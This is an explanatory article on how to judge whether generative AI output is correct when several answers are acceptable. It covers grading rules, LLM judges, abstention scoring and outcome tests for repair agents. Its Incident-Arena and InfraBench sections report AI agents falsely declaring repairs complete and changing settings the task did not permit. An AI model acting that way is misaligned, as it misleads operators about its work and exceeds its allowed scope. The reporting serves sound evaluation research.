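# How to tell whether generative AI output is right when more than one answer can be

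## What "right" means when several answers are acceptable

Generative AI is software that produces text, images, code or other material on request. Most systems that write text use a language model, a program that has learned from a very large body of writing which words tend to follow which. People use these systems to look up facts, repair computers, draft letters and plan trips, and some of the output is wrong. A developer who builds a product on a language model needs to know how often it is wrong, which requires a way to tell right answers from wrong ones.

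A calculation such as 7 × 8 is easy to check because it has one right answer. Most requests are more open-ended. In *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Jiang, Chai and colleagues used a model to sort real chatbot queries and counted 26,070 that allow many reasonable responses and 8,817 that do not. Van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues interviewed nineteen practitioners for *Results-Actionability Gap* (2026) and found that product teams often fall back on informal "vibe checks".

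### How a language model writes

A language model writes one token at a time. A token is a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark, and the model has a fixed vocabulary of tens or hundreds of thousands of them. At each step, as Hydari and Iqbal explain in *The Token Not Taken* (2026), the model computes a score for every token in the vocabulary, based on the text so far. A formula called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

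P(i) = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Here zᵢ is the score of token i and T is a setting called the temperature. The software usually draws the next token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. If there are only two possible tokens, with scores of 2 and 1, the higher-scoring one is drawn 73 percent of the time at temperature 1 and 88 percent of the time at temperature 0.5. Each draw depends on the text so far, so one different token early on can change the rest of the reply.

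Random drawing is only one reason the same question yields different answers. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) distinguishes it from unintended variation in the scores themselves, which shift slightly between identical requests because providers process many users' requests together and send successive requests to different chips. The model's input may change too. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), for instance, software fetches documents and gives them to the model to answer from, and those documents may differ from one day to the next. Hydari and Iqbal describe a customer support agent that asks a clarifying question in one run, checks the account in another and recommends passing the case to a person in another. Fixing the random draws makes a run repeatable only if everything else stays the same.

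### Four reasons why an answer is not unique

When two replies to the same question differ, one may be wrong, or both may be right for any of four separate reasons.

The same fact can be stated in different words, as in "The battery is at 80 percent" and "a fifth of the charge is missing." *How Correct Is Your Answer?* (Yotkova, Kastreva and colleagues, 2026) compares replies with a reference answer, which someone wrote or approved in advance. An exact reply repeats the reference, and an equivalent reply expresses its meaning in other words. Correct replies can also differ in their level of detail. *Diversity is Not Ambiguity* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "Where is the Colosseum?", to which Rome, Italy and Europe are all correct replies.

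One problem may have many working solutions that differ in substance. Two people who each name three cities in Europe can give lists with no city in common and both be right. Yotkova and colleagues call such replies alternative-correct. Timetables, computer programs and repairs are mostly solutions of this kind. A question's acceptable set is all the answers that should count as correct, and it may be far too large to write out.

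When ten samples agree on an answer, or five models do, it may still be one of several acceptable answers. Hou and Tang (2026), in *Many Solutions, One Answer*, tested whether asking a model the same thing many times reveals all the acceptable answers, using puzzles whose solutions they knew in full. In one task, a list of exclusions left exactly two, four or six valid ways to match five entities with five values. They put each puzzle to six models 32 times. With six valid solutions, the most common one would make up about 26 percent of the valid replies if a model chose evenly, but its actual share was 28 to 47 points higher. Different models also tended to give the same solution most often. Any two of them agreed on 63 to 91 percent of these puzzles, compared with about 30 percent expected by chance. The models could still produce the rarer solutions. In the three models that Hou and Tang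 studied most closely, the rarest of six solutions appeared in 4 to 10 percent of free replies, and in at least 95 percent once an added clue left it as the only valid one. On a second set of puzzles, reversing the order in which the prompt listed the possible values changed which solution was most common.

Researchers disagree about whether models converge in the same way on open-ended requests. Jiang and colleagues reported that they do, for requests such as writing a metaphor about time. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) replied in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that much of the measured similarity comes from answering the same prompt. They left open whether the convergence is real.

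Some facts change with place, date or definition. The emergency phone number, the legal drinking age and the end of the tax year all depend on the country. *INCLUDE-2.0* (2026), a set of test questions in many languages, classes a question as region-conditional if the same wording could have different correct answers in different regions because local rules differ. Models favor some places over others when answering such questions. In *Location Not Found*, Mor-Lan, Goldman and colleagues (2026) put them to 32 models without naming a country. In languages other than English, the answer that holds in the United States made up 26 percent of the correct answers in the data but appeared in 50 percent of the models' replies.

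The right answer can also depend on the date. China was a good answer to "What is the most populated country in the world?" until India overtook it. For *When Benchmarks Age* (2025), Jiang, Chang and colleagues looked up current answers to the time-sensitive questions in five widely used question sets. By July 2025, between 24 and 64 percent of the reference answers to those questions were out of date. These figures are approximate because the automatic look-up was right about 90 percent of the time. The right answer can depend on definitions too. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Table A-15. Alternative measures of labor underutilization* (2026) puts US unemployment in May 2026 at 4.3 percent on the official measure and 8.1 percent on a broader one, which also counts people who want a job but have stopped looking and people who can find only part-time work.

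Lee and colleagues call a question ambiguous if its valid answers cannot all be true under a single reading. "What is the capital of Georgia?" is ambiguous because Tbilisi is the capital of the country and Atlanta is the capital of the state. "Where is the Colosseum?" is not ambiguous, and neither is "How should I organize my desk?", which has many answers that do not contradict one another. This test works well for factual questions but less well for problems with many solutions. Two valid timetables may put the same class at different hours, so nobody could follow both, even though the request had only one meaning.

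Finally, some questions depend on taste or contested judgement, so the right answer can differ from person to person. For *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang and colleagues had 25 people compare each pair of responses to an open-ended query, and the raters often disagreed. Van der Maden and colleagues describe how Google's NotebookLM team tried to find out whether AI-written podcasts were entertaining. Yes-or-no ratings and fixed scales did not work, and one team member called humour "super contextual". In such cases, a majority vote records what most raters prefer, which is worth knowing, but it does not make the minority wrong.

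The boundaries between these cases are blurry, partly because a single reply often contains several kinds of statement. For *WildSEEK* (2026), three annotators sorted user queries into factual and more open kinds and agreed only moderately, scoring 0.62 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

### True, supported and good

People also use "right" loosely for three properties that a reply can have separately. They are easiest to see in a claim, meaning one statement in an output that could be true or false by itself.

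A claim is true if it fits the facts. A passage supports a claim if the passage, read alone, establishes it. Researchers also call this entailment, and they call an answer faithful or grounded when the documents given to the model support all its claims. *Averaging Bias* (2026) instructs its judge to treat a sentence as unfaithful if it adds anything that the source lacks, even if the addition is true. *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* (2025) separates explicit support from implicit support, where a reader can infer the claim although the document does not state it. A reply is good if it serves the person who asked by addressing the question, covering what matters and suiting the occasion.

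Each property can hold without the other two, as these invented cases show.

| Request and reply | True | Supported | Good |
|---|---|---|---|
| A user asks why a laptop will not start. The reply, given the laptop's manual, is that lithium is the lightest metal. | Yes | No, the manual does not mention it | No |
| The same user gets a tip to press the reset button, copied from an old manual. The current model has no such button. | No | Yes, by the old manual | No |
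| A writer asks for a metaphor about time. The reply is "Time is a thief." | Not literally | No | Yes |

Milder versions are common in practice. Ding, Nannapaneni and De la Cruz Weinstein point out in *Do LLM Attribution Metrics Transfer?* (2026) that an answer can be correct even when the sources it cites do not support it. An answer can also be faithful but fail the user. *Orbit AI* (2026) describes a case where the answer reports that evidence is missing, although the question was answerable. *Domain-Grounded Evaluation of LLMs in International Student Knowledge* (2025) gives the example of a student who asks what documents a country requires. The references list two, and the reply adds a plausible third. The reply is on topic and easy to use, but the references do not support the third document, which may or may not be required.

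Outdated documents can lead a model away from correct answers. In their study of ageing question sets, Jiang and colleagues tested models on one set that supplies a passage with each question. Without the passage, one model matched current facts more often than it matched the old reference answers, by 2.7 points. With the passage, it matched the old answers more often, by 12.2 points.

*The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues, 2026) shows how much confusing truth with support distorts measurements. In this literature, a hallucination is a fluent statement that is false or has no basis in the source. The paper sets out two rules for spotting one. Under the support rule, an answer fails if any claim in it lacks support from the reference answer. Under the truth rule, an answer fails only if a claim contradicts the reference or a specific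 detail, such as a name or a date, is false. The two rules give different results for one kind of answer, a correct one that adds a true detail missing from the short reference.

That sort of answer is common. People had marked 166 of 300 answers from one model as factually correct. When Valjakka and colleagues told GPT-5.4 to apply something like the support rule, it rejected 110 of those 166. Under the truth rule it rejected only 20, but it accepted 13 wrong answers instead of 1. The added details do seem to be a large part of the cause. In a separate test, removing them from the answers cut the share wrongly rejected from 53 to 23 percent. The results also depend heavily on which model does the judging. Claude Opus 4.7, under the same support-style instruction, rejected only 27 of the 166. Support is often what a developer wants to measure in RAG, but a developer who wants to measure truth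 has to tell the judging model to do that.

### A laptop that stops charging

In an invented example, a user asks a laptop maker's support assistant, "My laptop stops charging at 80 percent. How do I fix it?" The assistant is a language model with access to the maker's documents. Its reply contains six statements.

- S1: A battery-care setting is probably limiting the charge.
- S2: You can switch it off in the maker's power app.
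- S3: The same setting is in the firmware menu. (The reply cites the manual.)
- S4: If that fails, update the firmware. (The reply cites a support page.)
- S5: Keeping the limit slows battery ageing. (The reply cites the same support page.)
- S6: On a machine that stays on a desk, I would leave the limit on.

Firmware is the built-in software that starts the machine and controls its parts. The user or a technician can test S1 to S4 on the laptop, for example by switching the setting off and watching whether the charge climbs past 80 percent. Testing S5 requires evidence from elsewhere, because a battery ages over months or years and one laptop would prove little. S6 is advice, and whether it is good depends on how the user weighs longer battery life against a full charge on occasional days away from the desk.

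This short reply shows all four reasons for variety. Another run might word S1 quite differently. S2 and S3 are two routes to the same result, and either could solve the problem. S3 may be true for one laptop model or firmware version and false for another. Reasonable people could disagree about S6. A statement in the reply can also have one of truth, support and quality but lack another. S5 could be true even if the support page has nothing about ageing. S3 could match the manual word for word but be false because an update has removed the menu entry. S2 could be true and well documented but useless to someone whose employer has locked the app.

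### Measuring the checker

A checker is any person, program or model that labels an output right or wrong. A large language model (LLM) used as a checker is called an LLM judge. Mor-Lan and colleagues, for example, used one to read their models' replies, then reviewed 80 of its judgements by hand and agreed with 92 percent of them.

A single agreement figure hides the direction of the mistakes, so it helps to split it in two. The true-positive rate is the share of correct outputs that the checker passes. The true-negative rate is the share of wrong outputs that it rejects. Here are the counts for GPT-5.4 under the truth rule, from Valjakka and colleagues:

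| | People marked it right | People marked it wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Judge passed it | 146 | 13 |
| Judge rejected it | 20 | 121 |

The true-positive rate is 146 out of 166, or 88 percent, and the true-negative rate is 121 out of 134, or 90 percent. (Papers on hallucination often count a wrong answer as the "positive" case, which swaps the two names.) Overall, the judge agreed with people on 89 percent of the answers. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), an LLM judge for questions about statutes had almost the same overall agreement, 88 percent, but it passed 85 percent of the correct answers and rejected 97 percent of the wrong ones. That judge suits a developer who cares most about stopping wrong answers and can accept losing more correct ones.

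Some agreement happens by luck. Kappa is a measure of agreement between two raters that takes the luck out:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each rater uses each label. For the table above, pₒ is 0.89 and pₑ is about 0.50, so kappa is 0.78. In the same study, two people who independently labelled a sample of the answers reached a kappa of 0.81, so this judge came close to human agreement. Kappa can be much lower than raw agreement. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 LLM judges on MT-Bench, a collection of paired answers with human preferences, and found that 85 percent agreement corresponded to a kappa of about 0.48. Chance may not explain the whole gap, because the agreement figure leaves out pairs that people called a tie.

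*Balanced Accuracy* (2025) explains that kappa has a weakness when one label is rare. A hypothetical checker that passes 90 percent of correct outputs and rejects 90 percent of wrong ones has a kappa of 0.80 if half the outputs are wrong, but 0.14 if one in a hundred is wrong. Raw agreement can instead be misleadingly high, since a checker that passes everything would be right 99 percent of the time in the second case. The true-positive and true-negative rates do not depend in this way on how common errors are.

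Some checkers give a score instead of a verdict. The usual measure of their accuracy is AUROC, the chance that the score ranks a random wrong item as more suspect than a random right one. A value of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. Ding and colleagues measured how well several automatic scorers could tell whether cited evidence supports an answer. One scorer, a model trained to judge whether one text entails another, reached 0.90 on a set of short claims and 0.53 on a set of long answers.

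## Writing down what counts as a correct answer

A checker's measured accuracy depends on the labels used to test it, and those labels depend on what the developer counts as correct. The first practical step is therefore to define which answers are acceptable before anyone grades an output, because it is easy to adjust a rule to fit an answer after seeing it.

Poor labels can also lead to bad product decisions. In *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (Feng, Zhang and Chen, 2026), two models answered questions and stated how likely each answer was to be right. The researchers looked for the best way to adjust that confidence, using exact-match labels, which count an answer as right only if it repeats an entry on a list of references. They compared the results by Brier score, the average squared gap between the probability and the label (1 for right, 0 for wrong), so lower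 is better. On 141 test answers, the adjusted confidence had a Brier score 0.239 lower than the raw confidence under exact-match labels, but 0.103 higher under human labels.

For example, exact match marked one correct answer wrong. The raw confidence was 1.00, and an adjustment lowered it to 0.72. Measured against the mistaken label of 0, the adjustment reduces the squared error from 1.00 to 0.52, so it looks like an improvement. Measured against the correct label of 1, it raises the error from 0 to 0.08. If an assistant withheld every answer below 0.8 confidence, the adjustments would make it withhold 57 more correct answers in every 100 and only 8 more wrong ones. On a fresh set of questions, the loss was much smaller, at 0.017, and may have been due to chance.

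### Five rules, from strict to loose

The strictest rule is to require an exact string, which works for a part number or an error code. It rejects every other wording, so "eighty percent" fails against "80%", but it rarely accepts a wrong answer unless the reference is wrong or out of date.

A list of aliases adds other names and spellings of the same answer, but matching against it still rejects correct answers that nobody thought to list. On the 141 answers above, exact matching with aliases rejected 48 of the 115 correct ones and accepted none of the 26 wrong ones. A looser version, which passes any answer containing a listed string, rejected only 19 correct answers but accepted 2 wrong ones. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, checked three graders on 240 replies to trivia questions. Alias matching agreed with the adjudicated labels on 84 percent of the replies,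 and two LLM judges agreed on 95 and 97 percent. The alias grader also used a crude rule for spotting refusals, so missing aliases may not explain the whole gap.

A test of equal meaning accepts paraphrases of the reference answer but rejects correct answers that differ in substance. It can also be too strict about detail. The LLM judge in *Beyond Case Law* sometimes failed answers that were consistent with the official one but less specific, where human raters would have passed them. When *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) replaced the reference answers with different ones, LLM judges often ignored the new reference if it conflicted with what they had learned in training. Ignoring the reference could help a judge accept a correct answer when the reference is outdated, but it does harm when the reference records a local fact, such as a shop's own returns policy.

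A list of required facts can replace the single model answer. In *AraDynFact*, Iacobacci, Altam and colleagues (2026) had a model write questions from facts in Arabic Wikipedia, then graded each reply by whether it included all the key information in those facts. They marked partial replies incorrect and gave "I don't know" its own label. *IndustrialKnowEval* (2026) uses a similar all-or-nothing rule. It ignores extra content that does not contradict the reference, so a reply can pass with a false statement on some other point. It also fails any reply whose explanation differs from the reference, even if that explanation is valid. Each fact on the list that the user doesn't need adds another way for a good answer to fail.

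The loosest rule is a list of properties that any right answer must have. For "Name three cities in Europe," a program can check that the reply names three different places, that each is a city and that each is in Europe, so nobody has to write out every good reply. The rule accepts wrong answers if the list omits a necessary property. For example, a rule that checks only whether every class has a free room would accept a timetable that gives one teacher two classes at once. Including an unnecessary property makes the rule reject right answers. For programs and repairs, the most important property is usually the result, which an outcome check tests directly.

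When many outputs are acceptable, showing a judge one good example can make its judgments less accurate. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) varied what LLM judges saw. A reference answer helped on questions with a single answer but not on news summaries. A judge that saw a correct reference summary but not the article had a balanced accuracy (the average of the true-positive and true-negative rates) of 0.552, compared with 0.565 for a judge that saw neither. Seeing the article increased the precision of the judge's complaints (the share that pointed at real errors), but adding a reference summary undid 82 percent of that gain.

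### Grading against an incomplete list

Feng and colleagues built a grader called FactForm for questions whose reference list has gaps. For each question, software searches Wikipedia and a model writes a short factual note from what it finds. The search uses the question alone, so the answer under test cannot influence the evidence. An LLM judge then reads the question, references, note and answer, and fills in a form with five fields:

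1. whether the answer commits to anything
2. how it relates to the references
3. whether the note supports it
4. whether the judge's own knowledge supports it
5. whether it makes a false statement about the very thing asked

A program turns the form into a score. An answer that matches a reference gets 1. Any other answer gets 1 if the note supports it and 0 if the note contradicts it. If the note does neither, the score is based on the judge's own knowledge, with 0.75 for correct, 0.5 for unsure and 0 for incorrect. A false statement about what the question asked cuts the score to a quarter. The judge's overall estimate of whether the answer is right then makes up a tenth of the final score.

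The test used 998 answers from a public dataset, and annotators fact-checked 400 of them. The dataset's labels came from comparing answers with references. The researchers estimated that about 30 percent of the answers labeled wrong were factually correct, while only 4 percent of those labeled right were factually incorrect.

| Grader | Average score of wrong answers (ideally 0) | Average points lost by correct answers (ideally 0) |
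|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 0.01 | 0.82 |
| Answer contains a reference | 0.06 | 0.28 |
| BEM, a model trained to spot equivalent answers | 0.40 | 0.15 |
| LLM judge, right-or-wrong verdict | 0.03 | 0.20 |
| FactForm | 0.07 | 0.08 |

FactForm's AUROC was 0.985, against 0.930 for the best of the eight other graders. It does better because it rejects fewer correct answers, though it accepts more wrong ones than the plain LLM judge. On the answers the dataset marked correct, the plain judge made fewer mistakes overall, so a developer with a complete and current list of correct answers has little to gain from FactForm. FactForm also costs about four times as much per answer. When a different model did the judging, FactForm still ranked answers better but no longer had the lower average error.

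A grader can also report how an answer differs from the reference. Yotkova and colleagues rank eight classes of answer. Exact, equivalent and alternative-correct answers share the top place. Below them come answers with true additions, partial answers, answers with false additions, other wrong answers and finally contradictory ones. Their grader, CAP, rewrites the reference and the reply as full statements, then asks a model trained to recognize entailment how each bears on the other:

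D(a → b) = P(a entails b) + 0.30 × P(a neither entails nor contradicts b)

CAP = 0.85 × D(reference → reply) + 0.15 × D(reply → reference)

Suppose the reference is "Paris, Rome and Madrid are cities in Europe" and the entailment model is certain each time. The formula then gives these scores:

| Reply | Reference entails reply? | Reply entails reference? | CAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same three cities in other words | Yes | Yes | 1.00 |
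| Only Paris and Rome | Yes | Neutral | 0.90 |
| The same three, plus the fact that all are capitals | Neutral | Yes | 0.41 |
| Oslo, Vienna and Prague | Neutral | Neutral | 0.30 |

The incomplete reply scores higher than the one with a true addition, and a good list of other cities scores lowest. The measured scores show the same weakness. Annotators sorted about 1,000 answers from each of three models, and 10 to 24 percent were alternative-correct. CAP gave those answers average scores of 0.27 to 0.32. For one model, that average was lower than the 0.39 for plainly wrong answers. CAP does better than older measures of similarity: it put 78 percent of answer pairs in the right order, against 61 percent for the next best and 50 percent for guessing. But better handling of wording does not help much when a reply is a different solution, so for such questions the developer needs a list of properties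 or a source of facts.

### One place, one date and one definition

For facts that vary with context, the context has to be part of the reference. Feng (2026), in *GT-FENG*, states the condition as a formula. (This is Jiayu Feng. Zhexi Feng led the FactForm study.) An answer A is correct when

A = G(Q, J, T, D)

Q is the quantity, J the jurisdiction, T the time and D the definition. G is the value the rules set for that combination.

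Medicaid, the US public health insurance program for people with low incomes, is a good test because each state has its own income limits. The limits are percentages of the federal poverty level, an official income figure. For *Right Number, Wrong State?* (Feng, 2026), two models had to give three such limits for every state as of July 2025. The definition matters because some tables add a 5-point allowance, called a disregard, to the limit for parents and others leave it out. The question asked for the limit without it. For Oklahoma, Claude Sonnet 5.5 answered 41 percent both times. That was wrong, but three other records have the same value:

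| Record | Value | What differs from the question |
|---|---|---|
| Iowa, July 2025 | 41% | Jurisdiction |
| Oklahoma, 2018 | 41% | Time |
| Oklahoma, 2022, with the disregard | 41% | Time and definition |

An evaluator who compares the answer only with other states' current limits would conclude that the model had mixed up Oklahoma and Iowa, while one who looks only at Oklahoma's history would conclude that the model's knowledge was out of date. The question, the answer and the evaluator's records would be the same whether the model drew on Iowa's limit or Oklahoma's old one. Any method that uses only those three must therefore give the same result both times, and if it names one source, it will be wrong in one of the two cases.

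Feng measured how much this matters using 981 wrong answers, each given twice by one of nine models. When the reference set held only other states' current limits, under both definitions, 575 of the answers (58.6 percent) matched another state and nothing else. Feng then added older limits for the state in the question, its limits under the other definition, other numbers from its entries in the data book and some federal figures. Of the same 981 answers, the number that matched only another state fell to 325 (33.1 percent). The 250 no longer counted still matched another state but also matched an added figure, which in 244 cases came from the records of the state in the question.

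Part of that drop is due to chance, because a longer list of numbers matches more answers. To estimate this part, Feng shuffled each model's answers among the states and repeated the count. The share still fell by 15.1 points, compared with 25.5 originally. The other 10.3 points suggest a real link between the wrong answers and the records of the state in the question. Most of those 10.3 points came from four models, including Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

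One rule of thumb is to attribute an error first to the records of the state the question asked about. Feng tested this rule by planting a value in the prompt, so that the true source was known. When the planted value was the state's own 2018 limit, the rule found the right source every time once the records were complete. When the value came from another state, the rule was right 57 percent of the time. Its accuracy therefore depends on the mix of errors, which is what the evaluator wants to find out.

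More records do not always lower the count. In a test on French tax law, the share of wrong answers that matched only other versions of the law rose from 3.1 to 32.6 percent as Feng added versions, then fell to 21.4 percent after the addition of other amounts from the right version. (Those models answered from memory. A system that looks things up can also retrieve the wrong version.)

A developer who only needs to know whether an answer is right or wrong can stop at G. The extra records help find the cause of an error, since outdated knowledge and confusion between places need different fixes. The developer should also decide in advance how to treat a correct value stated under another definition. In the Medicaid study, such answers counted as neither correct nor errors.

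### Questions that leave something out

Users often omit the place, date or definition their question depends on. Research on this goes back to AmbigQA, a dataset from 2020. Its creators found that more than half the questions in a widely used collection had several plausible answers, as Su and Cardie (2026) recount in *Knowing but Not Showing*. They rewrote each ambiguous question once per reading and gave each version its own answer. In 2022, ASQA added long answers to the ambiguous questions. Lists of readings can be incomplete, like other reference answers. Tang, Tomov and colleagues (2026) found so many gaps and errors in AmbigQA that they prepared a cleaner set of 100 questions for *What Is a Clarification?*.

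Tang and colleagues let the right response depend on what the model can answer correctly. One of their examples is "Who voiced the snake in the Jungle Book?" The answer is Sterling Holloway for the 1967 film and Scarlett Johansson for the 2016 film. A model that can answer correctly for neither film should abstain, one that can do so for only one film should give that answer, and one that can do so for both should ask which film the user means. This is a sensible way to judge the model's decision, but it does not protect the user. Someone who meant the 1967 film gets a wrong name from a model that can answer correctly only for the later one. For grading the reply itself, it is safer to count every existing reading and to pass a single answer only if it identifies the film.

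A clarifying question deserves credit if the possible answers conflict and the question asks for the detail that would decide between them. *Asking What Matters* (2026) tests for the second condition by removing some of the details from a full description of a software problem. A question is useful if the full description answers it and the shortened one does not. "Provide more details" fails because it asks for nothing specific.

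The test set also needs clear requests, because otherwise an assistant that always asks for clarification would get a perfect score. In *CLEAT* (2026), the agent asked before answering on 85.6 percent of vague instructions, and it chose correctly between asking and going ahead on 84 percent of all instructions, vague and clear. Older models tended to ask too rarely. Su and Cardie tested ten, the newest from the GPT-4.1 generation. Most could recognize a majority of ambiguous questions when told to look for ambiguity, but in ordinary use none asked for clarification on more than about 5 percent of them.

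A list of alternatives is correct if every entry is true and states its condition, as in "Holloway in 1967, Johansson in 2016." Without the conditions, it is a set of guesses. FactForm gives an answer with several candidates a score of only 0.25, which is fair for a hedge but too low for a list that states its conditions. A list is also wrong when the evidence supports only one answer. *PReMind* (2026) tests answers that may draw on both a picture and a user's remembered habits. If a question is about the picture alone, a reply fails if it gives both the object's location in the picture and its usual location.

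An admission of not knowing needs a score of its own. Most tests give it zero, the same as a wrong answer, so a model that guesses can only gain. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, propose giving 1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one and t for abstaining, where t is between 0 and 1. A model that is right with probability p expects p points from answering, so answering pays only if p is greater than t. An equivalent scheme gives 0 for abstaining and deducts t / (1 − t) for an error. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) deducts 4 points, which makes answering worthwhile only when

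p − 4(1 − p) > 0, that is, when p > 0.8

Deducting points for wrong answers can reverse a ranking. In an invented example, two assistants get the same 100 questions. The first gets 60 right and 40 wrong. The second gets 55 right and 10 wrong, and says it doesn't know the other 35. The first has higher accuracy, 60% to 55%. But if a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong answer loses 4, the first scores −100 and the second scores +15. The deduction should reflect how much harm a wrong answer does in the product.

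Abstaining should earn credit only when the answer is unavailable. Kumar and colleagues describe a user who asked what it costs to add a second floor to a house. The assistant replied that the passages it had retrieved did not give the cost, although one gave a range of $100 to $300 per square foot. An LLM judge given only the reply found no error in any of three runs. When it was also given the passages, it flagged the error.

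A model can also abstain often without being good at judging when to answer. Moon told small open models the scoring rule and the threshold t. With t at 0.75, adding an instruction to reply with only an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20 to 91 percent. With that instruction in place, raising t from 0.5 to 0.9 changed the rate by less than one point, so the models were responding to the wording and hardly at all to the threshold. The larger models that Kalai and colleagues tested abstained more at higher thresholds, but at 0.75 and 0.9 all four scored worse than they would have by always abstaining.

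### The acceptable set for the charging problem

In the laptop example, the reference first has to specify the context: the laptop model, its firmware version, the version of the power app and the date. The first four statements might then have these entries.

| Statement | True if | Also accept | Reject |
|---|---|---|---|
| S1: a setting limits the charge | A charge limit is active on this laptop, or is the likeliest cause given what the user wrote | Any clear name for it, such as "charge cap"; a limit that an employer has imposed | A worn-out battery or a faulty charger, unless there is evidence of one |
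| S2: switch it off in the power app | This version of the app has the switch, and the switch removes the limit | Any description that leads to the same switch | An app or menu that this model lacks |
| S3: same setting in the firmware menu | The installed firmware has the entry | A different menu name that the user would recognize | An entry that an update has removed, even if the manual still shows it |
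| S4: if that fails, update the firmware | The maker offers a newer version for this model, and it could affect charging | Advice to check for an update first | Firmware for another model |

A reply needs only one of S2 and S3, as long as it works. It may also offer a route that is not in the table, if that route lifts the limit. But a reply that includes both S2 and S3 has to be right about both, because a user may try the wrong one first.

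The user did not name the laptop model. If the steps differ between models, a reply that asks for the model should pass, and so should one that gives the steps for each model under its name. If the steps are the same for every model, asking only delays the repair. "I don't know" should pass only if the maker's documents do not cover the problem.

Before relying on a grader, a developer can try it on answers whose correct grade is already known. *PReMind* does this with reference answers that must pass and deliberately bad ones that must fail, including generic filler, empty answers and instructions to the judge about what grade to give. For the laptop, the grader must pass "Turn off the charge cap in the power app" and fail "Check your settings," "Replace the battery" and a list of every setting in the app.

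## Testing troubleshooting steps by their results

Troubleshooting advice is easier to check than most open-ended output. The acceptable set may contain many repairs, but they all get the device working again. An outcome check tests what happens when someone follows the output, not how the advice is worded, so one test covers every valid repair. For the laptop, the test is whether the battery now charges past 80 percent, whichever menu the user went through.

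### The procedure

A full outcome check has five steps.

1. Reproduce the fault. Put a test machine into the faulty state and confirm that the symptom appears. For the laptop, switch the limit on, plug in the charger and watch charging stop at 80 percent.
2. Apply the steps exactly as written. The tester should not fill gaps from their own knowledge. If the reply names a menu that does not exist, that step has failed.
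3. Test recovery. Check the symptom the user complained about, under normal use and for long enough to rule out a lucky moment.
4. Test for damage. Compare files, settings and other functions with their state before the repair. A factory reset might restore full charging and also erase the user's documents.
5. Test that the repair lasts. Restart the machine, repeat whatever set off the fault, and check again.

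Two extra runs check whether the test works. A run with a repair known to work must pass, and a run in which nobody does anything must fail. If the do-nothing run passes, either the fault clears up on its own or the test measures the wrong thing.

If a symptom has several possible causes, the tester needs a separate setup for each one. S4 in the laptop example ("If that fails, update the firmware") applies only when switching off the limit has not helped, so testing it requires a second laptop with a different fault.

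### Incident-Arena

Online services suit this method because software can break, repair and test a copy of a service automatically. Fu, Drabla and colleagues (2026), in *Incident-Arena*, built 20 repair tasks on three applications: a workplace chat system, an online shop and a business management program. Each task starts a fresh copy of the application, plants one or more faults and simulates user traffic. An AI agent, meaning a language model that can run commands, then has an hour to find the problem, repair it and declare that it has finished. Ten models attempted every task three times at each of their reasoning settings, for a total of 3,000 trials.

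A repair has to pass two gates. The outcome gate measures whether the service has recovered. After the agent stops, traffic continues for 180 seconds while the software records the share of requests served properly, delays and errors. The limits for these measurements are based on recordings of the healthy application made before any trial. For the safety gate, the software restarts the affected service or triggers the fault again, then checks that the repair is still in place, that protected data is intact and that the agent changed only what the task allowed. The grading uses no language model, and missing evidence counts as a failure.

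| | Safety gate passed | Safety gate failed |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome gate passed | 1,139 | 990 |
| Outcome gate failed | 246 | 625 |

The outcome gate alone would have passed 71 percent of the trials, while 38 percent passed both gates. Fu and colleagues report a best pass rate of 64.3 percent, although their task-by-task results for the leading model, GPT-6 Astra, come to 60 percent. Averaged over all reasoning settings, GPT-6 Astra passed 59 percent and Claude Opus 5.5 passed 54 percent. These figures are uncertain because there were only 20 tasks, and the 95 percent interval for GPT-6 Astra runs from 43 to 74 percent. More reasoning helped little. Among eight models with the same five settings, the pass rate rose from 39 percent at the lowest setting to 44 percent at the highest, while the cost more than doubled.

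The failures fall into five main types, and one trial can belong to several.

| What went wrong | Failed trials |
|---|---|
| The fault, or damage it had done, was still there | 809 |
| The repair did not survive a restart or the next trigger | 782 |
| The agent declared success while the service was still outside its limits | 756 |
| The agent changed a setting that the task did not permit | 448 |
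| The agent ran out of time or steps before declaring | 317 |

(These counts are approximate. The failure analysis covers 1,948 failed trials, 87 more than the gate results imply.)

Partial repairs were common on the twelve tasks with more than one fault. In 595 trials, the agent carried out only part of the reference repair. Of those trials, 15 passed, and the agent declared 549 complete.

In the same records, checking the outcome sometimes gave a different result from comparing steps. Of the 2,967 trials with a usable log, 1,638 included every action in the reference repair, yet 672 of these failed. Some agents stopped while a backlog of work was still clearing. Others spoiled a correct fix, for instance by raising the number of database connections above its safe maximum. Of the 1,329 trials that lacked at least one reference action, 73 passed. A grader that looked only for the reference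 actions would therefore have accepted 93 percent of the successful repairs but rejected just 65 percent of the failed ones.

Before relying on the gates, Fu and colleagues checked them on all 20 tasks, once with a known-good repair and once with no repair. Every known-good repair passed and every do-nothing run failed. One run of each kind can expose a broken test, but it cannot show how often the test accepts a bad repair. They examined part of that question with a modified task in which a hidden process restored the fault about once a second, so no repair could hold. In 11 of 17 trials the agent reported success, each time after a test write to the database had worked before the fault returned. The outcome gate rejected all 11.

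### A fix that leaves the incident open

*InfraBench* (Gao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) includes a real incident from a university computing center that uses Pelican, software that lets research institutions share data. After staff rebuilt one server, its new identity did not match the entry in the network's registry, so users could not fetch data through it. A full repair has to correct the registry, bring the dependent services back and close the incident record.

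The task has 15 checks. Some agents stopped when they saw the status "approved", although the registry still held the old key. Others corrected the key but cut off a neighboring server. The better attempts got data flowing again and passed 14 checks, but left a marker showing the incident as open. One of the 54 attempts passed the cleanup check, with three attempts for each of 18 combinations of model and agent software.

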